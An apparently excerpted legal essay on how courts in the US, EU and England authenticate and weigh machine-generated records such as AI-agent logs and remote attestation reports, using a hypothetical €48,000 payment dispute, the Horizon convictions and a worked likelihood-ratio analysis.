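Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) mixes authenticity with reliability, although a genuine record can come from an inaccurate machine. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examined nineteen federal opinions that discussed the rule between January 2020 and April 2026. Courts found the evidence admissible, or potentially so, in twelve cases, but the party offering the evidence used this rule to authenticate it in only two. Thirteen of the opinions mentioned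 the simpler method of calling a witness who knows what the item is.

Since December 2017, a party has often been able to replace that witness with a written certificate. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generates. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data that somebody has verified by digital identification, usually a hash. Joseph's *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence* gives a security system's entry and exit records as an example under Rule 902(13), so a data-centre company could certify its custody logs under that rule. An engineer who copied the vendor's log and compared the hashes could certify the copy under Rule 902(14).

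The newer self-authentication rules were meant to save the cost of witnesses when nobody seriously doubts that an item is genuine. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) describes the 2013 court-martial of Chelsea Manning, where the judge would admit a screen capture from an internet archive only if the archive's records custodian travelled from San Francisco to Maryland to testify. Under the newer rules, the party sends the certificate and the exhibit to its opponent before trial. If the opponent doesn't dispute the process in time, no witness has to come. In the payment dispute, the customer would probably object, so the vendor should have an engineer ready to testify.

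The certificate also has to address the accuracy of the system that produced the record. The *Texas Law Review* essay describes a Mississippi case in which the court held that data on a UPS truck's movements weren't self-authenticating because the certificates didn't address the system's accuracy. A certificate for an attestation report should therefore explain how the measurement and signature work and why the result is accurate, rather than only certify that the file came from the vendor's archive.

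A certificate under Rule 902(13) leaves other objections open, such as hearsay. Hearsay is roughly an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Under the US rules only a person can make such a statement, so a processor's measurement isn't hearsay, but an execution record can also contain statements written by people. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* cites a criminal case, United States v. Browne, about Facebook chats. The appeal court accepted Facebook's business records as evidence of which accounts had exchanged messages and when, but not of what the messages said, because Facebook hadn't verified their content. The prosecution also had to link the "Billy Button" account to the defendant.

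The vendor's log raises the same issues. A certificate could establish that the software recorded a message from the finance manager's account at 09:29. If the vendor offers the message to prove that its contents are true, the customer can still object that it is hearsay, and the vendor has to show that the manager was using the account.

No court appears to have ruled on a remote attestation report. The evidence in the *Texas Law Review* essay came from sources such as phones, computers, GPS units and an Apple AirTag. The essay covers only federal opinions on one rule, so a ruling elsewhere is possible. Still, a vendor that relies on attestation should expect to explain the technology from the beginning.

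### Proposed Rule 707 and the draft on fabricated evidence

Expert witnesses in US federal courts must show under Rule 702 that their methods are reliable. A party might avoid this requirement by presenting an AI system's conclusion without an expert. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no evidence rule squarely prevents this.

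Proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability requirements for experts to machine-generated evidence. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a first draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting. That draft covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of simple scientific instruments, and many commenters thought this too broad. In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence and required an expert in all but exceptional cases.

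The revised draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. A processor that hashes memory and signs the result does none of these, so an attestation report would probably fall outside the rule. If an AI model read the vendor's log and judged it unaltered, the rule would probably cover that opinion. The draft committee note suggests that courts ask what records the system keeps, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it. Error rates would also matter, since some models wrongly flagged many genuine records in tests by Dai and colleagues.

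Rule 707 is not in force. The committee decided in May 2026 to consult technology experts before going further, and the revised text would need another round of public comment. The *Texas Law Review* essay estimates that the rule could take effect no earlier than December 2029. It may never take effect; Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

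The committee also has a working draft, Rule 901(c), for claims that someone used generative AI to fabricate an item of evidence. The challenger would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item was fabricated. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. The committee discussed fabricated evidence again in Boston on 15 October 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the draft remains unapproved.

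This draft could cover a log that a language model had rewritten, but it wouldn't cover a report signed with a stolen key unless someone had also used generative AI to fabricate the report. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has listed facts that might support a challenge, including inconsistent time stamps, gaps in the chain of custody, and a missing original file when a party offers only something derived from it. A vendor that kept only the "pass" result and discarded the raw report would be in a similar position to that party.

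### EU rules on time stamps and ledgers

Under Article 41 of the EU's 2014 eIDAS Regulation, a court may not refuse a time stamp as evidence solely because it is electronic or comes from an unqualified service. If the time stamp is qualified, meaning that its provider has passed an official approval process, the court must presume that its date and time are accurate and that nobody has changed the data since. The other side can try to rebut this presumption.

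An amendment in 2024 added similar rules for electronic ledgers. For a qualified ledger, courts presume that the entries are in the correct order and that nobody has altered them. Only a qualified provider can run such a ledger, so the public blockchains that Bindschaedler and colleagues used wouldn't normally get this presumption. A court may still accept their entries as evidence, but the vendor would have to prove that the order is correct and that nobody has altered the entries.

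Neither presumption covers whether the content is true or complete. Qualified status is still worth having for a vendor with honest records, because it costs very little and removes an argument about dates.

### England's presumption and the Horizon convictions

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. In criminal cases, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require a party relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, on the Law Commission's advice, and the common-law presumption took its place.

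The Post Office cases show how computer evidence can mislead a court. Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting software for Post Office branches, reported shortfalls in the accounts of many sub-postmasters, who ran the branches. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon, and the Post Office itself brought about 700 of the prosecutions. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in May 2024.

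How far the presumption was to blame is debatable. A defendant needed evidence of a fault to overcome it, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records. However, prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and the Court of Appeal based its decision largely on the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Stricter rules of evidence might have exposed those problems, but complying with the existing duty would have exposed them too.

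Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reforming the presumption in criminal cases. The presumption still applied when the consultation closed, but a party that wants to use it should check for later legislation.

Like the Post Office, the vendor in the payment dispute relies on its own system's records and also holds the evidence of that system's faults. A customer in an English court should ask early for error reports, software changes and a list of the staff who could edit the log. Published attacks on the processor model could also help the customer rebut the presumption that the computer was working properly, especially if the vendor owned the server.

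### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, and divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it:

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | Make the system technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
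| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

Other laws may require longer storage, and the storage period must suit the system's purpose. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. Zhao and colleagues report that the 2026 amendment moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products under Annex I. Articles 19 and 26 follow the same timetable as Article 12.

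These duties wouldn't have helped the customer in the payment dispute, because the payment took place before the duties applied and buying goods for a company isn't one of the uses in Annex III. Six months is also short for a commercial dispute. For a log from 14 May 2026, that period would have ended in mid-November, while English law, for example, generally allows six years to sue over a contract. The three articles also don't require signatures, outside anchors or time stamps. A customer that wants records it can use in court should specify them in the contract.

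### Weighing a valid report

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one account over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose that an honest vendor, whose claim about the machine and software is true, produces a valid report 98% of the time. The remaining 2% covers lost files and technical faults. A dishonest vendor manages to produce a valid report 20% of the time on its own hardware, but only 0.1% of the time on well-guarded hardware that belongs to someone else. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The ratios are:

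own hardware: 0.98 / 0.20 = 4.9

guarded third-party hardware: 0.98 / 0.001 = 980

To use a ratio, the reviewer multiplies it by the odds they gave the claim before the report arrived. If the claim seemed 20% likely, the odds were 1 to 4. A ratio of 4.9 raises them to 4.9 to 4, or a probability of about 55%.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Claim seemed 50% likely before | Claim seemed 20% likely before |
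|---|---|---|---|
| Valid report, vendor's own hardware | 4.9 | 83% | 55% |
| Valid report, guarded third-party hardware | 980 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Either report, on whether the manager approved the payment | About 1 | 50% | 20% |

The same report with a valid signature is 200 times stronger evidence when it comes from the guarded hardware than when it comes from the vendor's own hardware. In the vendor's case, a sceptical reviewer ends up barely above the "more likely than not" standard that a civil court normally requires.

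The attestation report provides almost no evidence about whether the finance manager approved the payment, because the machine would produce it either way. It could be evidence of approval if the measured software was built to refuse any payment without a valid grant, but the reviewer would still need to know that the agent had no other way to pay.

The result depends heavily on the success rate assumed for dishonest vendors. If they could succeed 1% of the time on guarded hardware by bribing a technician, the ratio would fall from 980 to 98. Lowering the honest vendor's rate from 98% to 90% would only reduce it from 980 to 900. Once the signature has passed, a reviewer should therefore spend more effort on checking who could access the machine than on the signature.

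Multiplying ratios is also risky when the pieces of evidence share a weakness. If two valid reports from the vendor's own server each have a ratio of 4.9, multiplying them to get about 24 overstates the evidence. A vendor with a stolen key could sign both, so the second report adds very little. Evidence that would fail for a different reason, such as a replay with a seed deposited in advance, adds more.

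Courts don't usually make such calculations. In a 1996 criminal case, R v Adams, the English Court of Appeal objected to asking jurors to use this kind of formula. A reviewer can still use it privately to notice when a conclusion depends on an assumption that nobody has defended.

### Missing records and the burden of proof

A reviewer can conclude that a claim is undecidable, but a court has to decide who wins. When the evidence leaves a point open, the party with the burden of proof, usually the one making the claim, loses on that point. If the customer sues to recover the €48,000, it may have to prove that the vendor broke the contract. But if the contract lets the vendor pay only with approval, the vendor may instead have to prove that it had approval.

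A missing record can be evidence against a vendor's claim. Using the invented figures for the vendor's own hardware, an honest vendor fails to produce a valid report 2% of the time and a dishonest one 80% of the time. The ratio is 0.02 / 0.80, or 0.025, so a claim that seemed 50% likely falls to about 2%. This assumes that honest vendors keep good archives, though. If 40% of them would have lost the report by now, the ratio is 0.5 and the claim falls only to 33%. The reviewer should find out whether the vendor normally keeps such records, and whether others from the same week survive, before drawing a conclusion from a missing one.

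Courts already treat the careless loss of records differently from deliberate destruction. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records for litigation and the lost records cannot be replaced, a judge can order measures to cure the harm. The judge can presume that the records were unfavourable to that party only if it intended to deprive its opponent of them. The intent requirement protects honest vendors, but intent is hard to prove when the log has been deleted.

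The EU's new Product Liability Directive is stricter. If a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes the product was defective. The directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates only individuals, so it wouldn't help a company that had lost €48,000.

There is a good case for resolving doubts against the vendor when it wrote the only record. The vendor could have kept a copy at little expense, while the customer had no way to make one. If a gap in the record would benefit the vendor, it also has a reason to create one. But a customer could exploit this rule by waiting until the vendor had deleted its logs on schedule and then bringing a claim.

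A contract can deal with both concerns by stating which records must be kept, by whom and for how long. If a record is lost within the agreed period, the doubt should count against whoever had to keep it, but only on claims that the record could have settled. A vendor that lost its filter log would then have trouble proving that the filter ran, but not that the bank received the instruction. The same rule should apply to the customer. If it runs the authorisation server and has lost the grant log for 14 May, it shouldn't win merely because the vendor can't produce the grant.

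Suppose the customer received the raw AMD report for the €48,000 payment on 14 May, with its certificates and nonce, and had a qualified service time-stamp them that day. An expert could still check the report in 2030, and it would support the claim about the machine unless later evidence showed that, on 14 May, the key had already leaked or the firmware was unsafe. If the vendor had kept only a "pass" result, the expert couldn't repeat the check, and without other evidence the claim would be undecidable.
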